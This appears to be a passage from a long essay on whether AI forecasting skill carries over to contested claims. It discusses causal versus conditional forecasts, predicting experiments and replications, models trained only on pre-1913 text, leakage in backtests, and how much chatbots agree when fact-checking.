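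Some of the error that looks irreducible may also come from evidence that people never read. A forecaster who has read local election results in Amharic can give a better probability than one who hasn't. This kind of error matters most for contested claims about the past. Chance can still change next year's election, but the virus behind COVID-19 either came from a laboratory or did not, so a judge is uncertain only because evidence is missing or was weighed badly. AI could therefore stop improving at forecasting elections and still become better than people at judging what has already happened.

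Astral Codex Ten's Scott Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but admits that he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He treats it as a test of whether the human level is special. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and stays there, he thinks that level may be special, and Narayanan and Kapoor might also be right about other skills, including persuasion and research. If AI keeps improving at forecasting, he expects it to keep improving at those skills too. In July 2026 he wrote that the answer should be fairly clear within a year and settled within two.

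Bots have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale. If they gained as quickly on the professionals in FutureEval, they would lead by about ten points in the summer of 2027. A single season could be enough to detect that lead, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would then be hard to defend. If the bots level off instead, six more seasons like those of 2026 would allow FutureEval to reliably detect a gap as small as two to four points. If the bots were still within that distance of the professionals in 2028, after two more years of rapid progress at other tasks, that would be good evidence for the prediction, particularly if systems built in different ways had all stopped at about the same score.

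Alexander's best guess in July was that bots were very slightly ahead in finance and people were very slightly ahead in everything else. The prediction concerns geopolitical events, so it would not be refuted if bots were better at forecasting share prices. Testing it would require separate scores for questions about elections, wars and treaties, which make up only part of each season's questions.

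The two sides would also have to agree on what help the human forecasters may use. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment with 991 people. An assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, which is much older than today's models, made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. People who can consult the best bot need never do much worse than it does, so we would learn little about human judgment from a contest that allowed this.

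Narayanan and Kapoor also leave open how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. This could matter a great deal in a close contest, because the review found that a simple statistical correction for over- or underconfidence improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, more than the current gap between the best AI and the best people. Researchers could apply the same kind of correction to the human forecasts. If an AI's lead then disappeared, the AI would have been better at expressing confidence but no better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

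## Does forecasting skill carry over to causes, policies and research findings?

AI forecasters now match the best people on questions whose answers are known within months, such as who will win an election. But many contested claims are about causes, such as the claim that the New Deal ended the Depression. Whether a good forecaster can be trusted on such claims depends on how much accuracy falls as questions become less like those in forecasting contests.

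### What happens if, and what difference it makes

A conditional question is about what will happen if some event occurs first, while a causal question is about what difference that event makes. The two sound alike but can have opposite answers.

Take an example from Astral Codex Ten, in which the Democrats want to know whether to nominate Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist congresswoman, for president. Socialists may do better in hard times, so her nomination would be a sign of an economic crisis, for which voters would probably blame the Republicans. Suppose the chances of winning are as follows (the numbers are invented):

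| | Newsom | Ocasio-Cortez |
|---|---|---|
| Economic crisis | 90% | 80% |
| No crisis | 50% | 40% |

Newsom's chance of winning is 90% in an economic crisis and 50% otherwise, ten points higher than Ocasio-Cortez's in each case. Suppose a crisis is as likely as not, and the party picks Ocasio-Cortez 80% of the time in a crisis and 20% of the time otherwise. The chance of a crisis is then 80% if she is the nominee and 20% if Newsom is. Her chance of winning as the nominee is therefore 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, and his is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%.

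Both conditional forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a party that relied on them would choose the weaker candidate. Historians can make the same mistake. If the government sent more New Deal money to the places with the worst slumps, the money could appear to have harmed those places.

The usual remedy is to make a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances and compare the candidates within each. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations. Alexander notes that nobody would ask people for so many forecasts, but an AI can make them easily. At least one company tries something like this, though no study has tested how well it works. The list of circumstances has to include everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. It also has to leave out consequences of the choice, such as how much money each nominee raises, because holding those fixed would hide part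 of the nominee's effect.

Customers may not notice which kind of forecast they are getting. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to one such product, two nearly identical probabilities mean that the condition does not affect the outcome. That is true of causal forecasts but not of conditional ones. If the chance of a crisis were 62.5% with Ocasio-Cortez as nominee and 37.5% with Newsom, conditional forecasts would give both a 65% chance of winning, even though the choice between them would change the chance of winning by ten percentage points.

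AI has had trouble even with ordinary conditional questions. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on these than on traditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a conditional question. Alexander, who reports this from conversations with people at the institute, gives no figures. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person, and expected better measurements within a few months.

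### Replaying a game

To measure causal forecasts, the institute is starting to use *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and replay it from that point as often as they like.

They could, for example, save a game in which two empires are at peace and continue it 1,000 times, then return to the same save, make one empire declare war, and continue it another 1,000 times. If that empire survives in 700 of the first set of games and 550 of the second, declaring war lowered its survival rate by 15 percentage points. An AI that had forecast a 15-point drop would be right. No hidden crisis could explain the difference, because the games started from identical positions. With 1,000 games of each kind, luck typically shifts the measured difference by about two points, compared with about seven points for 100 games of each.

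Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting *Civilization*, but Alexander points out that the gap between traditional and causal forecasting might be about the same in both. An AI that confused traditional with causal forecasting in *Freeciv* would be hard to trust on the causes of the Depression. Success in the game would be weaker evidence than failure, because the rules are written down and a forecaster doesn't have to decide which witnesses are lying.

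### Predicting experiments

Randomised experiments are the nearest real-life equivalent. Researchers can't replay an economy, but they can decide at random who receives a message or a payment. The groups then differ only by chance in other ways, so the gap between their results estimates a causal effect. If an AI predicts this gap before anyone publishes it, people can score the prediction as a causal forecast.

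*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, then calculated the predicted effects from the differences between versions. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts.

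GPT-4's training data could have included some of these experiments, but the correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the date the data ended. The researchers also had GPT-4 predict 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large studies that test many treatments at once. These correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that combining the AI's predictions with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

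GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects, which it put at about twice the real figure. A high correlation doesn't rule this out. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Halving the predictions would fix them, but researchers know to do this only because they have the real results. Without such results, nobody could work out the correction in a dispute about how much the New Deal raised employment. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026, Pew Research Center) found that simulated people also tend to overstate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

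Newer models have predicted the size of effects more accurately. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked the models to predict the results. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026, nearly all of them about randomised experiments. To compare effects on different outcomes, Vivalt expressed them in standard deviations. For example, if test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.05 is half a point.

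GPT-6 Astra, the newest model she tested, forecast 862 results from 21 papers that came out after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a rule that predicts the average effect in the other papers. The mean squared errors on these 21 papers were as follows (lower is better):

| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |
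| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| Always predicting no effect | 0.0400 |

Part of each error comes from the experiments, because results from a limited number of people differ somewhat from the true effect. Vivalt could subtract this part for 19 of the papers, which left errors of 0.0145 for Astra and 0.0323 for the average of the other papers. Astra also exaggerated much less than GPT-4 had. When it predicted that one effect would be 0.1 larger than another, the real difference averaged about 0.086.

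Vivalt took several precautions in case the results were in the models' training data. The models had no web access, and she excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier, such as in a talk or news story. She also prompted the models for any results they could recall. They produced none from the papers she kept but some from those she excluded, so the prompt can detect at least some memorized results. When she dropped up to about half the sample, starting with the best-predicted papers, every model still beat the average of the other papers.

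Vivalt's results are good evidence that AI can make useful causal forecasts, but they don't show that AI beats economists, because she compared it only with simple rules. Her sample may also be easier to predict than most. She dropped most of her original 14,103 questions because she couldn't match them to a single number in the finished papers, and studies with plans detailed enough to allow a match may be the most predictable.

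Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 predicted the results of one behavioural science experiment about as well as 119 experts did (*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*). The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) found that AI predicted neuroscience results better than experts did (*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*).

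Experiments usually change one thing at a time, whereas historical causes act together. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Whether public spending revived the economy in 1935 may likewise have depended on what banks were doing. Newer models may handle interactions better than GPT-4, but an AI's average accuracy on simple effects could still hide a weakness with interactions, which matter a great deal in history.

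### Predicting which findings will hold up

Researchers sometimes replicate a study, which means repeating it with new participants. Predicting the result of a replication is closer to judging a contested claim than predicting the result of a new experiment is, because the forecaster has to decide how much to believe a published finding.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes prediction markets on whether 30 findings would replicate, held in April 2023 before anyone had published the results. Some markets were for researchers in the relevant field, some for trading programs trained on 402 earlier replications, and some for both. The programs gave all 30 findings a better than even chance of replicating, but only 17 did. On the 15 findings for which researchers also had a market of their own, the final prices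 give Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.262 for the programs and 0.244 for the researchers. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The programs were not language models, so this is poor evidence about today's AI, but it does suggest that experts find the task very hard.

A formula without AI has predicted whether research findings will replicate about as well as expert markets. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) first use published results to estimate how large the true effects in a field tend to be, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. For a finding with a given p-value, they then calculate which true effects could have produced it and how often a repeat of the study would be significant in the same direction.

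On 70 findings in economics, psychology and social science, the formula had a Brier score of 0.216 and the prediction markets 0.220. The formula's probabilities fitted the actual replication rates well, while the markets seemed too optimistic, though the evidence for this is only suggestive (p = 0.084). The evidence for a difference in Brier scores is weaker still, since confirming a true difference of 0.004 would take about 4,900 findings if the scores vary as much as in the earlier example of two forecasters. The formula did better in economics and the markets in social science. Vu and Faridani tested the formula after the replications were finished, but they estimated it from the original studies alone, so it did not use the replication results.

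The traders could read the papers and knew their fields, but had no clear advantage over a formula that used only the statistical strength of each result. An AI that matched the traders might therefore be doing something equally simple. Comparing the AI with the formula would better test whether it had understood the research.

Replication also doesn't settle whether a finding is true. In experimental economics, Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has only a 25% chance of replicating in a study of the same size, because small studies often miss real effects. They put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16% before any replication. A successful replication lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, so an AI could correctly predict every failed replication and still not know which effects were real.

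### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have done particularly badly on AI. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

Superforecasters' errors about AI have mostly been underestimates, which is stronger evidence than a single surprise. In the 2022 tournament where they underestimated AI's chance of Olympiad gold, their median forecast for the cost of the biggest AI training run in 2024 was $35 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The research group Epoch estimated that the cost had already reached $60 million in 2023. The superforecasters expected this spending to grow by 6%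 to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Over five years, spending rises by about 70% at 11% a year and more than quadruples at 34%.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests one reason, that predicting no change works well until a change happens. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it takes 50 years on average to happen. Until then, a forecaster who says 0% every year has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. Even afterwards, their scores barely differ. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, the 2% forecaster has a Brier score of 0.0196 and the 0% forecaster has 0.0200.

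The way superforecasters qualify may add to the problem. Most of them finished a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical tournament run by an American intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most governments and borders stay the same from year to year, so such a tournament rewards caution about predicting change. Sempere adds that good forecasters may have adapted to a long period of slow technological progress.

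A forecaster may not notice that a question is outside the range where these habits work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer asked whether the question about Millennium Problems was harder than others. The superforecaster answered that it "didn't feel harder to forecast," but that only people's accuracy would show whether it was.

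Not everyone has underestimated AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers and found that their forecasts of 32 milestones seemed "just right" in the broadest summary. Some experts also doubt that AI is a special problem for forecasters, and the failed forecasts may largely reflect one mistake about the speed of progress. That mistake is still a problem for anyone relying on a general forecasting record, because thousands of good forecasts about elections and wars gave little warning of it.

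### A licence for opinions

AI companies mostly try to stop their chatbots from taking sides on controversial questions. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that this gives up a chance for better thinking where it may matter most. He also argues that people will eventually have to decide how AI should form opinions, or its opinions may be those of the companies, the government or whoever complains loudest. He suggests using the method that scores best on forecasting benchmarks, so that superforecasting becomes "the opinion layer of AI".

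Such an AI would describe what the country might look like under each candidate, without recommending one, and voters would choose according to their own values. But these descriptions are forecasts of what difference each candidate would make, and nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters are good at forecasts of this kind.

The proposal also assumes that a method that is reliable on questions with known answers is about as reliable on questions nobody can score. More forecasts on the same kinds of question do little to support this assumption. If an AI gets 85% of 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts right, luck typically moves that figure by only about one percentage point. But if its accuracy typically varies by 15 points between kinds of question, its accuracy on an untested kind is uncertain by about 15 points, and another 10,000 ordinary forecasts would not change that. Testing it on twenty different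 kinds of question would help much more, because the results would show how far its accuracy tends to fall when the kind of question changes.

*Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found this problem in models that predict people's behaviour from descriptions of psychological tasks. The models passed standard checks by picking up accidental patterns in the data. Under new experimental conditions, some of their predictions were badly wrong or reversed the true relationship.

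Whether forecasting skill carries over probably depends on where it comes from. Part of a good score comes from using base rates and expecting things to stay the same, which helps little in deciding whether a virus came from a market or a laboratory. Another part comes from reading more evidence than anyone else and weighing it sensibly, which should help with both forecasting and judging contested claims. An AI's record on questions where base rates and expecting no change work badly would therefore be better evidence than its overall score that its opinions on contested claims are reliable.

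An AI could also deserve trust on unfamiliar questions by being less confident about them. The models in Vivalt's study gave a range for each result, meant to contain it 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained 75% to 83% of the results, and the models tended to give wider ranges where their errors were larger. But the results all came from similar economics studies. The 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem suggests that even excellent forecasters can stay confident when their methods no longer work.

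Alexander is unsure that his own proposal works for long-term or very strange events. He asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He still supports the idea, reasoning that the question was outside the range where such forecasters are good. He may be right, but people could say the same of any verdict they dislike. To prevent this, someone would have to decide which questions the AI's record covers before anyone sees its answers.

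A good record also doesn't help people choose between forecasters who both have one. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected AI to be more transformative than the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters did, although both groups had done well on short-term questions. Both would have passed a test of past accuracy. Such a test could still be used to rule out AI systems that do badly on questions with known answers, and people could extend it gradually to conditional questions, then experiments, then disputes about the past that new evidence later settled.

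## Can disputes that were later settled serve as a test?

Decisive evidence has settled some disputes about facts, so we now know the right answers. Researchers could choose a date before that evidence arrived, give a model only what people knew by then, and ask it for a probability. If, across many disputes, the model leaned towards the right answer earlier or more confidently than the experts of the time, it would have judged contested claims better than they did.

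### Three disputes that ended

In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. *Quantum Abduction* (2025) recounts that his evidence included matching fossils on both sides of an ocean, scratches left by glaciers in what are now the tropics, and geological features that continue from Africa to South America. Most geologists thought the continents were fixed, and many ridiculed him, especially because he couldn't explain what would move a continent. In the 1960s new instruments revealed that the seafloor was spreading, and geologists accepted that the continents move.

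Nobody polled geologists in 1930, but suppose a typical one would have given continental drift a 10% chance of being true. A model given the same literature that estimated 40% would still have wrongly rated drift as more likely false than true, but its Brier score would be 0.36, compared with 0.81 for the geologist (lower is better). To reach 40%, the model would have to treat the missing mechanism as only moderate evidence against drift, since people often observe an effect long before they can explain it.

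A dispute over crystals would test how far a model defers to a famous name. In 1984 Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported an alloy whose atoms formed an orderly pattern that never repeats, which most crystallographers thought impossible. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, argued in 1985 that the alloy was a cluster of ordinary crystals grown together. Later experiments supported Shechtman, who won a Nobel Prize in 2011.

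The dispute over whether Thomas Jefferson, the third American president, had children with Sally Hemings, a woman he enslaved, lasted nearly two centuries. A journalist published the claim in 1802, and Hemings's son Madison repeated it in 1873. Jefferson's white grandchildren said his nephews had fathered the children, and most of his leading biographers rejected the claim about Jefferson until late in the twentieth century. In 1998 DNA tests linked a descendant of Hemings's youngest son to the Jefferson male line and not to the nephews' family. Most historians now accept that Jefferson was the father, although the DNA alone could not distinguish him from other men in that line. A model judging the dispute using only evidence available in 1990 would have to weigh the two families' conflicting testimony and notice that records place Jefferson at home around the time Hemings conceived each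 of her known children.

In all three disputes, the view that most experts had rejected turned out to be right. A test made up only of such cases would reward a model for always backing the minority view. Suppose the minority view proves right in 25 of 100 disputes. A contrarian who always gives it an 80% chance has a Brier score of 0.49 over all 100, far worse than the 0.19 of a cautious judge who always gives it 25%. On the 25 disputes where the minority was right, the contrarian scores 0.04 and the cautious judge 0.56. A fair test therefore needs plenty of minority views that were wrong, such as the claim by chemists in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature.

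*The Coherence Principle* (2026) takes some of these precautions when testing a rule for choosing between physical theories. It applies the rule to four past episodes, including one where the rule apparently fails, and uses only principles that experiments had confirmed before each episode. The paper acknowledges that hindsight could still have influenced the exercise.

### Models that have read only old text

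Any current model has read that continents move, so it could answer correctly about the dispute over continental drift from memory. The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the dispute ended.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM. It has 7.24 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of this text came from books in Harvard's library. Teaching the model to answer questions could also have introduced modern ideas, so for each example answer the researchers used only words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of words like "the" and "this".

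They then checked whether information about later events had leaked into the model. They took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured the probability the model assigned to a short description of each. The model assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913, whereas a modern model's probabilities stayed about the same throughout.

Surprise is an imperfect measure, however. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840. Its surprise relative to a modern model's was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But surprise also rose by 9% to 20% in other models trained on older text, including one whose training text contained the history book used for the test.

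Luo and colleagues therefore also asked their model directly about 1,744 of the events. It correctly explained and dated 6.2% of those up to 1913 and 0.1% of those afterwards, or about one of the 1,168 later events. This low rate doesn't rule out leaks, because the model forgot most of its training text and would also have forgotten most of what leaked. If leaked events were as easy to recall as older ones, one correct answer would suggest that about 16 of the later events had leaked. If answers don't need to include the correct year, the estimate rises to about 34, or 3%.

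The researchers traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way library catalogues date journals. A catalogue may give every volume the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can be listed as Victorian.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. In the test by Luo and colleagues, its conversational version explained and dated 34.5% of events before its cutoff. But Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, and an earlier version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, so researchers could not use that earlier version to test whether an AI would have foreseen the New Deal's effects.

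### Too ignorant or too well informed

Models trained on old text are still too weak for the test to mean much. On a hard set of school science questions, mostly with four options, TypewriterLM got 27.9% right and Talkie 35.6%. Guessing would get about 25%, and a modern model with only four billion parameters got 51.6%. Part of the gap arises because the questions are in modern English, which is unfamiliar to the older-text models. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some everyday reasoning questions in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40% and the modern model's fell from 66% to 54%. Still, a model that barely beats guessing at school science is unlikely to judge a scientific dispute better than geologists did in 1930.

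Part of the problem is the quality of the text. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, training on books transcribed by conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a big improvement, but it would only match a model from 2022.

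A much stronger model could instead pretend not to know the answer. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can take on the perspective of a particular time and place. Its 866 questions draw on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. One question is what can be said about the fate of the soul after death, and the model must give an answer that might have appeared in a particular religious magazine in 1903.

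Talkie came first when the researchers measured how probable each model found the authentic answer compared with wrong or anachronistic ones. Its Brier score was 0.157, slightly better than the 0.161 of a modern model more than five times its size. When models had to write their own answers, Talkie was far behind:

| Model | Knowledge and inference | Writing to fit a social context |
|---|---|---|
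| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65.0 | 26.0 |
| Talkie, conversational version | 22.6 | 32.9 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and authentic passages average about 90 in the last column. Underwood and colleagues did not test people, since people don't normally imitate the writing of 1870.

GPT-6 Astra can evidently write very much like someone from 1884, but it can still draw on later knowledge when it does. Asked to judge continental drift as a geologist of 1925, it might reject drift, which would show only that it can reproduce what geologists thought. Or later knowledge might influence its answer and make it look far-sighted. Neither answer would show how it would have weighed the evidence without that knowledge.

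Another option is to disguise the dispute. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of rival explanations, including Shechtman's and Pauling's. The model had to choose which one reinterpreted the existing theory, which is not quite the same as choosing which was true. It was right 87% of the time with the real names. Replacing every name with a meaningless label reduced its accuracy to 48%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50% on the crystal dispute, but stayed at 100% on Einstein's relativity because the model could recognise the formula.

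The model seems to have recalled these disputes rather than judged them. But its accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on two cases the researchers had made up, and it can't have recalled those. Some of the drop may therefore come from the labels, which make an argument harder for anyone to follow.

### Knowing the facts and weighing them

A model could also fail a test on settled disputes because it didn't know enough history. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, had historians write 400 questions about China's imperial civil service examinations, along with 10,891 criteria for marking the answers. They tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. On the questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, the best model scored 28 out of 100 and half scored below 15. With better instructions, a different model scored 36. The models were particularly bad at integrating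 conflicting viewpoints, which is the tested skill closest to judging contested claims. None met more than 23% of the criteria for that skill, though there were only 97 of them.

Much of the low score seems to reflect missing knowledge. Nearly 60% of the criteria were about organising facts. On historical reasoning, the best models were competitive with a group of about 20 history professors and doctoral students, but on facts and definitions they were far behind those who could consult books. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five tests of historical ability and found that models' scores fell sharply when they had to write answers instead of choosing from a list, and when the test material was less likely to be in their training data. He concludes that historical reasoning is beyond the leading models. His paper predates GPT-6 Astra. He also found that many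 of the tests mix recall with reasoning, so his results can't show how well a model would reason if given all the documents.

Access to documents helps. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 18.6% of a set of difficult history questions with ordinary online search, and 28.5% with tools for reading scans, translating text and searching archives. The model was the same, so the improvement came from finding and reading more evidence.

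To test judgment alone, researchers could give a model a file of documents and reveal them in order of date. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) sets out a similar method for biology. A model estimates the probability of a hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene, and updates it after reading each earlier finding. The weight it gives to a finding is

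ln(odds after reading it / odds before).

The change in a model's log odds after it sees a finding is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the model has implicitly used. A model that goes from 20% to 50% has given the finding the same weight as one that goes from 50% to 80%, because both have multiplied the odds by 4. In the case of continental drift, this measure could show whether a model was right because it gave weight to the glacial scratches or because it had favoured drift from the start.

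### How the answer gets back in

The main practical objection is that the answer can reach a model even when researchers try to keep it out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how this happens with search engines. Websites update articles without changing the date, so a page dated 2022 may describe events from 2024. Today's search engines also rank old pages by what people now consider important. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it was then one of many institutions in a very large city. An AI that used this search to judge the origin of COVID-19 from old evidence would get a hint from the ranking.

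Old books have similar problems, because modern editors add introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that the newest AI transcription tools sometimes insert modern facts into old text.

The choice of dispute can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the question is being marked in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Likewise, if opening a laboratory's records could prove a leak but never rule one out, a model told that the records had settled the matter could infer a leak without knowing any virology. Researchers should therefore use only disputes that the evidence could have settled either way.

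Even a faint trace of the answer matters. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaky forecast as an average of the honest forecast and the true outcome. If a fraction w of the forecast comes from the leak, the Brier score shrinks by

1 − (1 − w)².

Suppose a model would give continental drift a 40% probability without knowing the outcome, but half the weight in its forecast comes from leaked knowledge that the theory was vindicated. Its forecast rises to 70%, and its Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, a 75% reduction. Leaks improve scores most when the outcome surprised people at the time and later writers covered it thoroughly, as with every famous scientific vindication.

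Comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training ended won't reliably show whether answers leaked into its training. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that had all resolved after their training. Four did noticeably better on the older questions, even though they couldn't have seen the answers, because models know more about the period just before their cutoff. A better check adds a similar model that was trained too early to know any of the answers. If the newer model's advantage over it is much larger on disputes settled before the newer model's cutoff than on later ones, the extra advantage is probably due to leakage.

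Researchers can also replace the search engine with a fixed collection of dated documents and choose obscure disputes, such as who wrote an anonymous pamphlet. Obscurity seems to keep models from answering from memory. Underwood and colleagues removed 60 names from passages in little-known books and asked four models to fill them in, and the models got none right in 240 attempts.

The only complete protection against leakage is to record the verdicts of today's strong models on several hundred open disputes and wait for some to be settled. But the models would be long out of date by the time they could be scored.

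### Would success carry over?

Gao and colleagues dropped questions so contested that historians couldn't agree on how to mark them. Any test with an answer key has to do something similar, and the settled disputes that remain may be easier to judge than unsettled ones.

Disputes that were later settled were probably easier to judge than those that remain open. A dispute usually gets settled because the evidence is strong, and some of that evidence was probably available early on. Wegener, for example, already had matching fossils from separate continents when he proposed continental drift. Settled disputes also tend to be about what happened, such as whether continents moved or who fathered a child, while many lasting ones are about why something happened.

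The best reply is that some disputes are settled by luck. The Jefferson question ended because Hemings's youngest son had an unbroken line of male descendants and scientists had learned to compare their DNA. If that line had died out, historians would have had the same letters and testimony and might still be arguing. The later DNA test did not make the evidence available in 1990 any stronger. Other disputes are settled because a box of letters survives or a government that kept its archives closed falls. Disputes settled by such accidents should resemble unsettled ones more closely than disputes settled by steady research do. Researchers could score a model on the two groups separately and check whether it does worse on disputes that took longer to settle. If its accuracy were about the same for disputes that lasted five years and fifty, it would be more reasonable to trust it on those that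 have not ended.

Some disputes about causes have been settled too. In the 1990s many doctors believed that hormone therapy protected older women from heart disease, because women who took it had fewer heart attacks. In 2002 a large randomised trial found no such protection. If a model had read the studies from before the trial and identified the possibility that healthier women were choosing the treatment, it would have shown a skill that historians of the New Deal also need.

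But no trial will ever settle what the New Deal did, and a model that is good at spotting bias in medical studies may be bad at judging the causes of a single event. Invented worlds could provide part of the missing test. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws to discover. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes pairs of worlds that allow the same kinds of observation. One world follows a famous theory, and its twin has a different hidden mechanism, so a model that repeats what it remembers will be wrong about the twin. Models did fail in some of the twins, though the researchers have not yet shown that memory was the reason.

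## How do AI models judge disputed claims today?

People already ask AI to settle arguments. Between February and September 2025, users of the social network X asked two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, about 1.67 million times to check posts, according to *@Grok Is This True?* by Renault, Mosleh and Rand. Many of these posts are probably easier to judge than the origin of COVID-19, but the chatbots must still weigh sources without a confirmed answer to check against.

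### Five models and a thousand claims

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) compared five leading models' verdicts on the same 1,000 claims, which users had submitted to the fact-checking platform Lenz. Jordanov is Lenz's chief executive, and the other two authors are students. Lenz benefits if people think it risky to rely on a single chatbot, but it has published the verdicts, so anyone can check the counts.

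The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. All five could search the web. Each had to choose one of five verdicts, from "true" to "false", and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Fable 5 returned no usable answer on 145 claims, so the study used an older Claude model for those. Nobody had established the correct verdicts, so the study measures agreement, not accuracy.

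The five models gave the same verdict on 365 of the 997 claims that all of them answered, or 37%. At least three agreed on another 520, but they rarely all agreed on anything between "true" and "false":

| Verdict of the majority | Claims | All five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 502 | 54% |
| Mostly true | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly false | 76 | 11% |
| False | 148 | 51% |

On 34 claims (3%), one model answered "true" and another "false". In an earlier round that Lenz ran in May, this happened on 21% of claims, and the models were unanimous on 33%. Those models were older, and most couldn't search the web. Lenz also changed the claims and the list of verdicts between the rounds, so better models may explain only part of the drop in disagreement.

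A claim can have only one best verdict, so when two models disagree, at least one is wrong. Even if the most common verdict were always right, 1,130 of the 4,985 answers (23%) would be wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which answers are wrong, because a model that disagrees with all the others may still be right.

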